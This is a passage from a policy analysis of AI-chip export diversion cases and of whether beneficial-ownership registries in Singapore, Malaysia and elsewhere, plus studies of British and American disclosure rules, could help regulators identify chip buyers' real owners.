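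In November, Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies obtained 917 servers from Aperia International, another Singapore company, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi was a key officer of both buyers. Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that the other four people face charges of fraud, along with money laundering or fraudulent trading. None of the reported charges is for hiding an owner.

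Epoch AI values the transactions linked to Aperia at about $250 million and those of another defendant, Li Ming, at $140 million. The two add up to the $390 million that prosecutors mentioned in 2025.

The 917 servers average about 22 per purchase, spread over two companies. This resembles the invented example in which Mr Zhao splits his orders among six buyers, and it is where searchable declarations might have helped most. Anyone reading them could have linked Shi to both companies, if the form asked who ran a company as well as who owned it. But these sales predated the November 2026 rule, so BIS would ordinarily have received no filing to search.

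Singapore's prosecutors are already using ordinary fraud law against false statements to suppliers, so a signed ownership form would only add one more statement to test under that law.

### Chinese-owned buyers and empty offices

Some Chinese-owned buyers can get the chips without smuggling them. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found Nvidia chips at Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Haslam's two Californian buyers are also Chinese-owned.

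Journalists identified the owners without a government filing, so the main problem was the gap in the rules for domestic sales. That gap is wider now that American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN. With a domestic filing, BIS would have known which chips to watch when the companies resold them. The buyers would have had little reason to lie in the filing, because a truthful answer would not have made the original sale illegal.

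*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia but said it did not know how they had got to China. The customer may have lied from the start, or may have resold the servers in good faith to someone who then moved them to China. If the customer had disclosed its owner at the first sale, investigators would at least have known whom to ask.

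BIS cleared two Chinese companies to buy H200s, but when New York Times reporters looked for them at their addresses, they found empty offices, and the buildings' receptionists did not know the companies. Executives of the two companies had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The article does not show that anyone diverted chips.

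If the applications had named the companies' owners and managers, a licensing officer could have searched for the links that the reporters found. This use of disclosure requires the fewest changes to the existing system, since BIS already had the applications and could have refused them. But BIS also had the companies' addresses, and if it did not notice that an office was empty, it might not have searched for the owners' names either.

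### Sorting the cases

The table groups the cases by what seems to have gone wrong. In the Super Micro case, Company-1's owners are not public, but the alleged deception was about where the servers went.

| What failed | Case | Size | Status | What a truthful owner's name would have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or unclear owner | Megaspeed | $4.6 billion imported; 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; company denies wrongdoing | Possible Chinese links, before the 2024 investigation |
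| Hidden or unclear owner | Yuan and Gong | $30.3 million detained | Charged; pleaded not guilty | A link to Shenzhen, if the form covered exporters and "adapters" |
| Hidden or unclear owner | Two approved H200 buyers | Not public | Press report; no proof of diversion | Possible links to sanctioned firms |
| Known owner, false end user | Super Micro's Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Alleged | Probably little |
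| Known owner, false end user | Earthmade | Over $300 million | Alleged | Little |
| Known owner, false end user | Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | Admitted | Little |
| Known owner, false end user | Janford | 400 chips exported; two exports stopped | Alleged | Little |
| Known owner, false end user | Zheng, Kelly and English | $61.8 million order, blocked | Alleged | Perhaps a link between the Thai companies |
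| Known owner, false end user | Singapore server case | $390 million | Alleged | A link between two buyers, if the form covered managers |
| Later resale | Chinese-owned US companies | Not public | Press report | A reason to watch for resale |
| Later resale | Gigabyte servers in Shanghai | Not public | Unexplained | Someone to question |
| Too little known | Malaysian seizure | $12.2 million | Under investigation | Unknown |

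Hidden ownership explains a minority of the cases, but it could explain a much larger share of the diverted computing power, because Megaspeed alone accounts for 39 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The list predates the Earthmade charges, and adding them would lower Megaspeed's share a little. If Megaspeed's census finds the missing chips, hidden ownership will explain almost none of the diversion on the list.

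The table probably understates hidden ownership, because it includes only schemes that someone noticed, and a hidden owner is harder to notice than a false end user. A visit to a false end user can expose the fraud by revealing an empty warehouse or a rack of dummy servers. When the buyer has a hidden owner, every server may be at its declared location, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

American front companies are probably overrepresented, since US prosecutors can reach their owners, documents and bank accounts far more easily than those of a trading company in Singapore. Prosecutors also don't have to prove who owned a buyer to convict someone of exporting without a licence, so they may have left out ownership details they knew about, or never looked for them. If investigators have found only a quarter of the diversion, as Epoch AI assumes, the undetected schemes could easily change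 how the groups rank.

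## Can a Southeast Asian buyer's stated owners be checked?

Malaysia has a registry of company owners, but its trade minister says the government does not know which companies import AI chips. BIS receives many of those companies' names in export records and licence applications, but has no right to search the Malaysian registry. Foreign exporters cannot search Singapore's ownership registry either. An American who wants to check a stated owner therefore has to rely on public company records, the owner's consent, a bank or another government. These routes could expose a careless lie, but they might all fail to detect a well-chosen stand-in for the real owner.

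### The international standard

Countries keep ownership records largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF revised Recommendation 24, its standard for companies, in March 2022. It now expects countries to draw on the company itself, a government registry or an equally efficient alternative, and other sources such as banks where they help. The information has to be accurate and up to date, and officials must be able to get it quickly. Nominees should disclose whom they act for, or hold a licence. FATF does not require countries to make the records public.

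FATF and its regional partners grade each country's laws from "compliant" to "non-compliant" with the recommendation. They separately grade how well the country actually prevents criminals from misusing companies. The grades go out of date quickly. FATF's 2015 report on Malaysia and 2016 report on Singapore, for example, came before either country had a central ownership registry. FATF also keeps a "grey list" of countries under extra monitoring. It added Vietnam in June 2023 and the British Virgin Islands in June 2025, and asked both for better ownership information.

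A chip seller would learn little about a particular buyer from a good FATF grade. FATF mainly wants investigators to be able to find a company's owner once they suspect a crime, whereas BIS needs a reliable name before the servers ship.

### Singapore

Singapore's company registrar, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), has collected the names of companies' owners, which it calls "registrable controllers", centrally since 30 July 2020. A new company must file on the day it registers, according to ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*. Companies listed on the Singapore Exchange are exempt, according to ACRA's *Setting up & maintaining a Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*. Under the Companies Act, a controller is someone who has more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or who has significant control by other means. Ms Ong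 would count because she appoints Tembusu's directors, even though she owns no shares.

A company has seven calendar days to update its register and then two business days to tell ACRA, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2025). It must also check every controller's details once a year (Allen & Gledhill, *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024*). Late filing can bring a fine of up to 25,000 Singapore dollars. The Companies Act punishes a wilful false statement in a required document with up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 50,000 Singapore dollars, or both.

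The yearly check would catch an old address or an unreported share sale. It is less useful against a stand-in, because the company asks the stand-in himself whether he is the owner. ACRA encourages companies to attach the controllers' replies and may ask for them later, but those replies come from the people whose ownership is in question.

If a company has no controller, or can't identify one, it names its chief executive or a director with executive control instead. An official who finds a name in the registry must therefore check whether that person is the owner or only the manager.

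Singapore has gone further than most countries in requiring disclosure of nominees. Under ACRA's *Guidance on Register of Nominee Shareholders for Companies*, nominee shareholders must tell the company that they are nominees and give details of the person they act for. Companies must also file details of nominee directors with a central register, according to ACRA's *Registers of Nominee Directors Guidance for Companies* (2025). Existing companies had until 31 December 2025 to file details of their nominees.

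A Singapore company's public profile now shows whether a shareholder or director is a nominee, but only government agencies can see whom the nominee represents, according to Infoproff's *Business register in Singapore*. If the clerk who holds Tembusu's shares for Mr Zhao had obeyed the law, an exporter in California could see that she was a nominee and ask for the real owner's name. If Tembusu had also told BIS that it had no nominees, the profile would contradict its declaration.

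### Malaysia

Malaysia uses a lower threshold of 20 percent. Under the Companies Commission of Malaysia's *Guidelines for the Reporting Framework for Beneficial Ownership of Companies*, revised in January 2025, a person with at least that share of the company's shares or voting shares is a beneficial owner, even if they hold the shares through a nominee. A person also counts if they can appoint or remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's votes, or if the board always follows their recommendations. Someone who only gives professional advice does not count.

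In the Meranti example, someone who owned half of the blacklisted firm would indirectly own 21 percent of Meranti. A 25 percent threshold would not cover him, but Malaysia's lower threshold would if Meranti were a Malaysian company. In the version with three 20 percent shareholders, Malaysia would also require the name of anyone who owned one of those companies outright.

No company is exempt from the Malaysian rules. A company that a foreign government owns or controls must report the relevant government office as its beneficial owner. An accurate entry for a Chinese state-owned company's data-centre subsidiary in Johor would therefore show the state's role, even if no individual owned a share.

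The company itself must verify its owners' identities and ownership, using documents such as passports and shareholder agreements. It must send its shareholders a notice at least once a year, and giving false information in reply is an offence. The registry holds each owner's date of birth and passport or identity-card number, which would help BIS distinguish between people with the same name.

A new Malaysian company has up to 60 days after appointing its company secretary to collect, record and file its owners' details. A shell company could order servers and resell them within that time. Later changes can take 28 days to reach the registrar, because the company has 14 days after receiving the information to update its own register and another 14 to file.

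In Malaysia, as in Singapore, a company that can't identify its owner can name a senior manager instead. It must keep proof that it sent at least two notices to the shareholders concerned. Tembusu's Malaysian equivalent could therefore write twice to a holding company in the Caribbean, get no answer, and lawfully file a senior manager's name. But the company must record why it named a manager. BIS could ask for that explanation and treat a missing owner as a reason to withhold a licence.

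The Attorney General's Chambers' *Companies (Access to the Register and Information Relating to Beneficial Ownership) Regulations* (2025) allow only listed parties to see the registrar's information on beneficial owners. The list includes Malaysian enforcement agencies, the central bank, government purchasers, and banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, but not foreign governments or foreign exporters. Transparency International Malaysia, an anti-corruption group, has urged the government to reconsider these restrictions.

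### The other countries and the holding companies

Since 2018, a presidential regulation has required companies in Indonesia to report at least one beneficial owner. Beneficial owners include people with more than 25 percent of the shares, votes or profits, and people who control the company in other ways. Indonesia's investment law also voids agreements under which one investor holds shares in a company for another. This may deter honest investors from making such agreements, but it gives a smuggler's nominee another reason to hide the real owner.

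Thailand has relied more on public shareholder lists and customer checks by banks. Thais can face up to three years in prison under its Foreign Business Act if they hold shares for foreigners to get round limits on foreign ownership. A Thai nominee for Mr Zhao could break that law, but a public list that showed only her name would not help anyone find him.

Vietnam introduced beneficial ownership reporting on 1 July 2025. It covers people who hold at least 25 percent of a company's capital or voting shares, and people who control important decisions such as board appointments. Companies founded before that date generally had to add their owners only when they next changed their registration, so an older trading company could go without an entry for some time.

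A buyer in any of these countries may belong to a holding company elsewhere. Hong Kong companies have had to keep a register of "significant controllers" since March 2018, but they don't file it centrally. Law enforcement officers can inspect the register, and a knowingly false entry can bring up to two years in prison. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since late 2020, so an ultimate parent headquartered there triggers the licence requirement, whoever its human owners are.

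A law that took effect in January 2025 requires British Virgin Islands companies to report their owners to the registrar. The ownership threshold is 10 percent, as in the declaration sketched earlier, so in the Meranti example Angsana would have to report Ms Lin, who owns 30 percent of it. But an ordinary exporter cannot search those records, and a company's registration in the islands does not show where it is headquartered.

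In the table, the entries for the last five places describe laws in force by late 2025.

| Place | Who holds the owners' names | Threshold | Nominees | Who checks | False entry | Who may look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Registrar and company | Over 25 percent, or control | Status public; name of person behind them closed | Company; registrar may ask for documents | Up to two years in prison | Government agencies |
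| Malaysia | Registrar and company | 20 percent, or control | Real owner must be named | Company | An offence | Malaysian agencies, banks, people the owner authorises |
| Indonesia | Law ministry and company | Over 25 percent, or control | Agreements void | Company, notary and ministry | Warnings and blocked services | Agencies; public on request |
| Thailand | No central ownership registry | None | A crime if used to evade foreign-ownership limits | Banks check customers | Penalties for illegal nominees | Shareholder lists are public |
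| Vietnam | Registrar and company | 25 percent, or control | Indirect stakes count | Company | Fine | Government agencies |
| Hong Kong | Company only | Over 25 percent, or control | Real owner must be named | Company | Up to two years in prison | Law enforcement |
| British Virgin Islands | Registrar | 10 percent, or control | Person behind them must be named | Company's registered agent | An offence | Mainly government agencies |

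### How an exporter could test a name

Suppose Tembusu declares that Mr Zhao owns it through Banyan and Casuarina, and that all three companies are in Singapore. The distributor can buy each company's public profile and follow the shareholders up the chain. If Banyan's profile listed someone other than Casuarina, the distributor would have a good reason to stop the sale. Even if every profile matched the declaration, Mr Zhao might still hold the shares for someone else.

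The search becomes harder if Banyan is in another country. Hong Kong companies list their shareholders in public annual returns, so the distributor could continue if Banyan were registered there. The search would probably end if Banyan were registered in the British Virgin Islands, where companies' lists of shareholders are not public. The distributor could ask Banyan for a certified copy of its list, but would then be relying on the company it was trying to check.

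Malaysia's access rules offer a more promising way to check a buyer's stated owners. A beneficial owner can authorise another person in writing to see the information about him, and the regulations do not say that this person must be Malaysian. An exporter could make that authorisation a condition of sale, pay the registrar's 20-ringgit fee (about $5), and compare the entry with the buyer's declaration. BIS could require the same authorisation with a licence application. The registrar can still reject a request, so BIS would need to know in advance that Malaysia would cooperate.

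The authorisation covers only the owner who signs it. If Mr Rahman owned 40 percent of a Malaysian buyer and authorised a search, the registrar could confirm his entry without revealing who owned the other 60 percent. BIS would have to require an authorisation from every declared owner and check that their stakes added up to 100 percent. Even then, it could not search for an owner the buyer had left out.

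Anyone who obtains information this way must report a discrepancy to the Malaysian registrar within 30 days, and failing to report it is an offence. If Mr Rahman told BIS he owned 40 percent of the buyer but the registry showed a different figure, the exporter would have to report it. The registrar could then order the company to correct its entry. Checks on chip buyers would also make the registry more accurate for Malaysian investigators.

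These searches mainly identify people and shareholdings. The American licence rule also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. A company might have its registered address at a Singapore law firm while its managers, staff and main bank account are in Shenzhen. An exporter would need evidence of where the company is run, such as office leases or where its senior managers work.

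### Asking another government

A government request could obtain ownership information that no exporter can see. Singapore's agencies can look up the person behind a nominee, and Malaysian investigators can inspect both the registrar's information and the company's supporting documents. If an official found Mr Zhao's name in the nominee register but the clerk's name on the BIS declaration, Tembusu would have to explain the discrepancy.

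It is less certain that Singapore would search its registry for an ordinary licence application. ACRA says law enforcement agencies may use the registry to administer or enforce the laws they are responsible for, and an American licence requirement is not obviously one of those laws. Singapore has prosecuted its chip cases as fraud against suppliers, so evidence that a buyer had lied to a supplier would give its police a clearer reason to search the registry. A signed ownership declaration could provide that evidence if someone had grounds to suspect it was false.

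BIS could also ask for help from FinCEN, which exchanges information with similar agencies abroad through the Egmont Group. A foreign agency may be able to provide bank reports or ownership data, but it can limit how the recipient uses them. Prosecutors may have to make a separate formal request before they can use the records in court. That can work for a long investigation, but months of legal correspondence between two countries would be too slow for a routine licence application.

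Political support may speed up some requests. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore. The two governments have also agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Wong's offer concerns the use of chips, so BIS would still need to ask whether it extends to ownership records.

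### Banks and commercial data

A bank has information that a company registry lacks. When Tembusu opened its account, the bank should have asked who owned and controlled the company, and it has since seen who pays the company. If the clerk supposedly owned a business worth millions but all its money came from Mr Zhao, the bank could see the contradiction. Malaysian banks can also compare a customer's answers with the registrar's information, and must report any discrepancy.

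Bank secrecy usually prevents an exporter from seeing a bank's records of the buyer's owners. The buyer can authorise its bank to confirm details, but a short letter confirming that the buyer has an account in good standing is little evidence of who owns the buyer. The exporter should ask the bank which owners it has on file and whether the money for this order came from the buyer's normal business.

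Banks have the opposite weakness from exporters. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, an exporter has detailed information about a product, its uses and its transport, while a bank has mostly customer and payment records. A bank cannot tell from an invoice for "computer equipment" whether the boxes contain office laptops or H200s. But the institute also notes that banks already look for shell companies in money-laundering cases, and can use the same methods to find shells that buy controlled goods.

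Firms that sell ownership data can search many countries' registers at once and find buyers that share a director or address. Some also have trade records showing what a company has imported from other suppliers. These connections can reveal more of a buyer's history than a single company profile.

Such research has limits even when specialists do it. After studying corporate records and Southeast Asian trade data, Kondi could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Bloomberg and The New York Times had reported that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. A distributor checking a lesser-known, six-month-old trading company would normally have much less information. Kondi recommends checking end users after the sale and treating compliance as a continuing duty, which would catch some changes that a search on the day of purchase would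 miss.

### The joint alerts to banks

FinCEN and BIS have tried to combine what banks know about customers with what export officials know about goods. In June 2022 they issued a joint alert asking banks to watch for payments connected with Russian and Belarusian evasion of export controls. They expanded the alert in May 2023 and issued a further notice in November 2023 to cover evasion elsewhere in the world.

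The alerts list warning signs for banks. One sign in the May 2023 alert is a customer that lacks or refuses to provide details about end users, intended uses or company ownership. Another is a new customer that trades in certain sensitive goods and was founded after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A single sign may have an innocent explanation, so a bank should consider it alongside the rest of the customer's business.

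A bank that becomes suspicious files a report with FinCEN. The alerts give banks a phrase to include in these reports so that officials can find the ones about export controls among the many more about fraud and drug money. FinCEN reported in September 2023 that banks had identified nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions after the first alert. Some of those transactions may have been lawful.

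The same method suits several of the chip cases, such as the one in which shipping companies paid Earthmade. If BIS also had an ownership declaration, it could compare the declared owner with the people and companies named in the bank's report.

The warning may come too late to stop a sale. An American bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, and it may not detect anything until the payment arrives. A bank in Singapore reports to Singapore's authorities, not directly to FinCEN. An American bank that relays the payment may see only Tembusu's name and the seller's, not Tembusu's ownership file. These alerts would be more useful to BIS if it told banks which companies were buying large numbers of AI chips, although it would have to protect confidential business information.

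### How the region's governments police the chips

Malaysia introduced its own permit rule on 14 July 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment (transfer between ships or aircraft along the way) of high-performance AI chips of American origin, as Fortune also reports. The government told companies to notify it at least 30 days before such a movement if they knew or reasonably suspected that someone would misuse the goods.

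The permit rule gives customs officers a Malaysian law to enforce, so they don't have to rely on American export rules. They used it when they stopped the mislabelled servers in October 2026. But it applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a company that imports servers for a local data centre may not need a permit. This helps explain why the government can require permits for AI chips and still not know who has them.

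AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply after the November 2026 US rule. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. Data-centre operators need those answers before they can decide which tenants to investigate.

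Malaysia's government planned to notify the developers of 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The News International reports that the government later ordered the developers not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed or its six blacklisted affiliates. Customs and other enforcement agencies will help review past shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

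Checking the companies behind 117 projects should be manageable. If each project had one operating company, searching for all 117 would cost 2,340 ringgit, or about $570, at the registrar's standard fee. Tracing owners through foreign holding companies would take far longer. The list of projects also would not include every trading company that imports servers, so a company like Tembusu could still go unnoticed.

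That is why Johari's request for the importers' names matters. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026), he wants to add the companies and data-centre operators to Malaysia's own registry and monitor whether their equipment moves elsewhere. BIS could send him the buyers' names, and Malaysian agencies could look up their owners and report suspicious matches. American law keeps licence applications and export records confidential, but officials may disclose them if they decide that doing so serves the national interest. The two governments could start with large buyers and see whether the exchange produces useful leads before asking every company to file additional forms.

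Malaysia and the United States may disagree about what to do with a Chinese owner's name. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the American rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia may therefore help find an owner who is smuggling chips but refuse to treat Chinese ownership as grounds for excluding a company. An agreement to share owners' names would need to specify whether BIS could use them to deny licences as well as to investigate suspected diversion.

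Singapore has its own reasons to cooperate. Its government has warned companies against using their connection with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its ministries are consulting affected businesses and looking for ways to preserve trusted companies' access to chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). The United States has agreed to follow up on such arrangements (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). BIS could offer faster licences to Singapore buyers that let ACRA confirm their owners. Honest companies would then have a reason to consent, and BIS could spend more time on those that refused.

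## Have ownership rules worked against money laundering?

Studies of rules that require companies to name their owners have found mixed results. Purchases of British property through companies in tax havens fell after a 2022 law required foreign companies to name their owners. The closest precedent for ownership disclosure by chip buyers is a series of American orders to name the people behind cash purchases of homes, and the best study of those orders found no measurable effect.

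### Asking for an untraceable company

International standards require firms that set up companies to find out who their customers are. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers to test whether the firms do this. In 2010 and 2011 their team sent 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results with a second round of about 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021.

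Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company to limit his legal liability, cut his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers randomly varied his nationality and story, so that some consultants looked ordinary and others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014). A firm passed if it demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID, usually a passport. It partly passed if it accepted an uncertified copy, and failed if it asked for no identification.

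| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Refused the business | 10.5 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Wanted certified ID | 9.7 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Wanted uncertified ID | 10.2 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7 percent | 10 percent |

In the first round, 22 percent of the firms that replied wanted no identification. A customer would have needed about 11 emails, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 10 a decade later. Findley and colleagues don't put much weight on that small change, because some firms had closed, others had opened, and the team had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time. But the experiment showed no improvement, even though many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime.

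Firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries. A customer needed more than 25 emails to find an untraceable company offshore, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of the American firms that replied, more than 40 percent offered a company without asking for ID. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a related experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries followed the rules less often. Laws seem to matter somewhat. Findley and colleagues scored the strictness of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010, and the score explained about 17 percent of the variation in how well local firms complied.

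The firms also paid little attention to how risky a customer looked. The team found the same weakness in banks when it sent more than 13,000 emails asking to open accounts for shell companies. This counts against the exporter-led approach, which depends on sellers looking harder at suspicious buyers. A server distributor has more to lose than a firm that sells companies for a few hundred dollars each, but the result suggests that private firms left to judge risk for themselves may ask every customer for the same documents.

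The experiment could have made the firms look either laxer or stricter than they were. The researchers judged the firms by their emails, and some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. But the researchers tested only whether a firm asked for a passport, not whose passport it would accept. If Mr Zhao had sent a certified copy of his clerk's passport, the firm would have passed the test and still sold him an untraceable company.

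### The British company register

Britain began collecting the names of "people with significant control" over its companies in 2016. As in Singapore, the test is whether someone holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or controls the company in another way. The register is free to search, but for years the registrar, Companies House, accepted whatever companies wrote. Findley and colleagues mention entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

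Global Witness, a campaign group, searched the whole register in 2018. It found about 4,000 owners whose listed dates of birth made them under two years old, and more than 300,000 companies that claimed to have no controlling owner. Many of these companies may have been telling the truth, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody who owns more than 25 percent. The counts include only entries that look wrong, so they don't give an error rate for the register.

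Under a 2023 law, Companies House has been able to question and reject filings since March 2024. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and owners on 18 November 2025, and existing ones had to complete them over the following year. The checks should remove implausible entries, such as toddlers and a "Mr Christ", but they can't establish that the person who passes is the real owner. It is too early to measure whether they have deterred anyone.

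Britain's disclosure rule had a clearer effect on Scottish limited partnerships, a type of business that money launderers had often used. New registrations fell by more than 70 percent "overnight" once the partnerships had to report their owners, according to Brookings. That happened years before the identity checks, so people can react to a disclosure rule even when nobody verifies the answers. But this simple before-and-after count doesn't show how many of the people who abandoned the partnerships were criminals, or whether they stopped laundering money. Someone who wanted secrecy could set up a different kind of entity or go to another country.

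### Foreign companies that buy British property

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain required foreign companies that own property there to enter their beneficial owners in a public register. A British-regulated professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, has to verify the details first. A foreign company that hasn't registered can't become the legal owner of property it buys, and usually can't sell or mortgage what it already owns. It can also be fined daily, and its officers can go to prison.

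*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared new purchases by companies registered in tax havens with those by companies registered in other foreign countries. Companies in havens had more secrecy to lose, so a law against secrecy should have affected them more. Purchases by haven companies fell relative to purchases by the others.

This is hard to interpret because Britain was imposing sanctions on rich Russians in the same months. The fall persisted when Collin and colleagues left some favoured tax havens out of the sample, so it is less likely that a few places account for the whole result. The gap between the haven group and the comparison group would also exaggerate the real fall if buyers replaced their Caribbean companies with ones in ordinary countries, because each switch would remove a purchase from the first group and add one to the second. The study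 also counts purchases rather than crimes, and some of the buyers who stayed away may have been celebrities who wanted to keep their addresses private.

Even so, this is the best evidence that naming owners can change what people buy. It comes from a rule under which an outsider checked the name and buyers without a registered name could not complete the purchase.

### The American orders on cash purchases of homes

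American banks have to identify the people behind a company that borrows money to buy a house. If the company pays without a loan, no lender checks who they are. In January 2016, FinCEN tried to close this gap with geographic targeting orders, which are temporary reporting rules for particular places. The orders applied to title insurers, which protect buyers against faults in a property's legal ownership and which nearly every buyer uses. When a company bought an expensive home without a loan, the insurer had to report everyone who owned 25 percent or more of the company.

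The structure resembles that of the proposed chip filing. A private firm involved in the sale asks the buyer for its owners' names and passes them to a government agency, which keeps them confidential. Unlike a licence application, the report reached FinCEN after the sale closed.

FinCEN began with homes above $1 million in Miami and $3 million in Manhattan. It added more areas until the orders covered 22 counties, and in 2018 it lowered the price threshold to $300,000 in every area covered. The first order also applied only to payments by cash and certain kinds of cheque, so a buyer could avoid it by using a bank transfer.

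Two studies used the same property records from the website Zillow and reached very different conclusions. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, who summarised their work in ProMarket (2018), concluded that the orders had cut companies' cash purchases by about 70 percent, after comparing them with other purchases. *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) found almost no change.

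### Why the two studies disagree

The 70 percent fall probably came from gaps in the data. Hundtofte and Rantala identified corporate buyers by a code in Zillow's records and dropped every sale where the code was blank. According to Collin and colleagues, the code was missing for 46 percent of corporate buyers but for fewer than 1 percent of individuals. It also went missing much more often from 2016, just as the orders began, so dropping the sales without it made corporate purchases appear to fall.

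Collin and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that buyers left the code blank to avoid the orders. Zillow or its suppliers seem to have added the code after the sale. Codes for sellers disappeared too, even though sellers had nothing to report. Many of the buyers without a code had "LLC" or "Corporation" in their names, so leaving it blank would have done little to hide that they were companies. When Collin and colleagues extended the original chart to the end of 2019, corporate cash purchases appeared to return to their old level even though the orders were still in force.

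Collin and colleagues instead looked for words such as "LLC" in the buyer's name. They started with 39 million sales and kept about 22 million, from 289 counties with good enough records. They then compared the change in counties under an order with the change in counties not yet under one. Corporate cash purchases fell by roughly 4 percent, with a margin of error from an 18 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. Mortgaged purchases by individuals, which the orders didn't cover, fell by about 6 percent.

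They tried 144 versions of the calculation, and only four gave a statistically significant result. They also looked for the changes that a frightened money launderer might make:

- Purchases by new companies, and by companies from the secretive states of Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, did not fall overall.
- Buyers did not switch to trusts, which the orders left out.
- Banks filed about as many reports of suspicious activity in the affected counties as before.
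- Prices did not bunch just below the reporting threshold.

Home prices in New York do bunch just below $1 million, where a 1 percent "mansion tax" begins, so buyers there clearly know how to adjust a price by a few dollars to stay under a limit. Few of them seem to have minded giving an owner's name enough to do the same to avoid disclosure.

Miami and Manhattan, the first two places under the orders, are a possible exception, though something else in those two markets probably caused the falls there. Purchases through new companies fell by about 30 percent, and purchases through companies from the secretive states fell by about half, but ordinary mortgage purchases fell by similar amounts.

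### Were there few launderers, or did they not care?

Collin and colleagues consider two explanations for their result. Perhaps the orders scared off money launderers, but there were too few of them for the effect to show up among the honest buyers. Or perhaps there were many, and they carried on because nobody enforced the orders.

They favour weak enforcement as the explanation, and their evidence is strong. Title insurers had filed 23,659 reports by August 2019, at most 89 percent of the number they should have filed. By 2020 FinCEN had examined one title company out of 29, and that took it three years. FinCEN also took more than two years to contact law enforcement agencies systematically about the reports. The orders set out no clear way to verify a name. Six agencies and two task forces used the reports in investigations, but officials knew of no case in which a report had led to the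 seizure of a property.

The case against the other explanation is weaker. Collin and colleagues note that 37 percent of the reports involved someone whom a bank had already reported for suspicious activity, but banks report many innocent people, partly to protect themselves. By a stricter measure, nearly 7 percent of the reports matched people or companies in FBI cases. If the orders had driven away a group of that size, corporate cash purchases would have fallen by about 7 percent, well inside the study's margin of error. The study rules out a 70 percent fall, but the orders could still have deterred a good share of the criminals.

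The same problem would affect judging a chip filing by counting orders. If 5 percent of buyers were diverters and half of them gave up, orders would fall by 2.5 percent, and the order for a single large data centre could hide the change.

The orders do not seem to have hurt the market much, since Collin and colleagues found no lasting effect on house prices. Investigators could still search the names, even though collecting them deterred nobody. That might help with a later investigation, but it is a smaller benefit than FinCEN had hoped for.

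### The nationwide rule and the courts

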